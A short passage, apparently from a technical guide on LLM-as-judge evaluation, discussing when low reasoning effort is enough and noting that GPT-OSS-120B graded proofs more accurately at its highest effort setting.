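This result supports using low effort to check an answer against a reference, but it doesn't show that low effort is enough when the judge has more to work out. For example, GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer errors grading proofs at its highest effort setting than at its lowest. A developer can therefore test low effort alongside reasoning on and off, and use higher effort only in the categories where it produces more correct verdicts.
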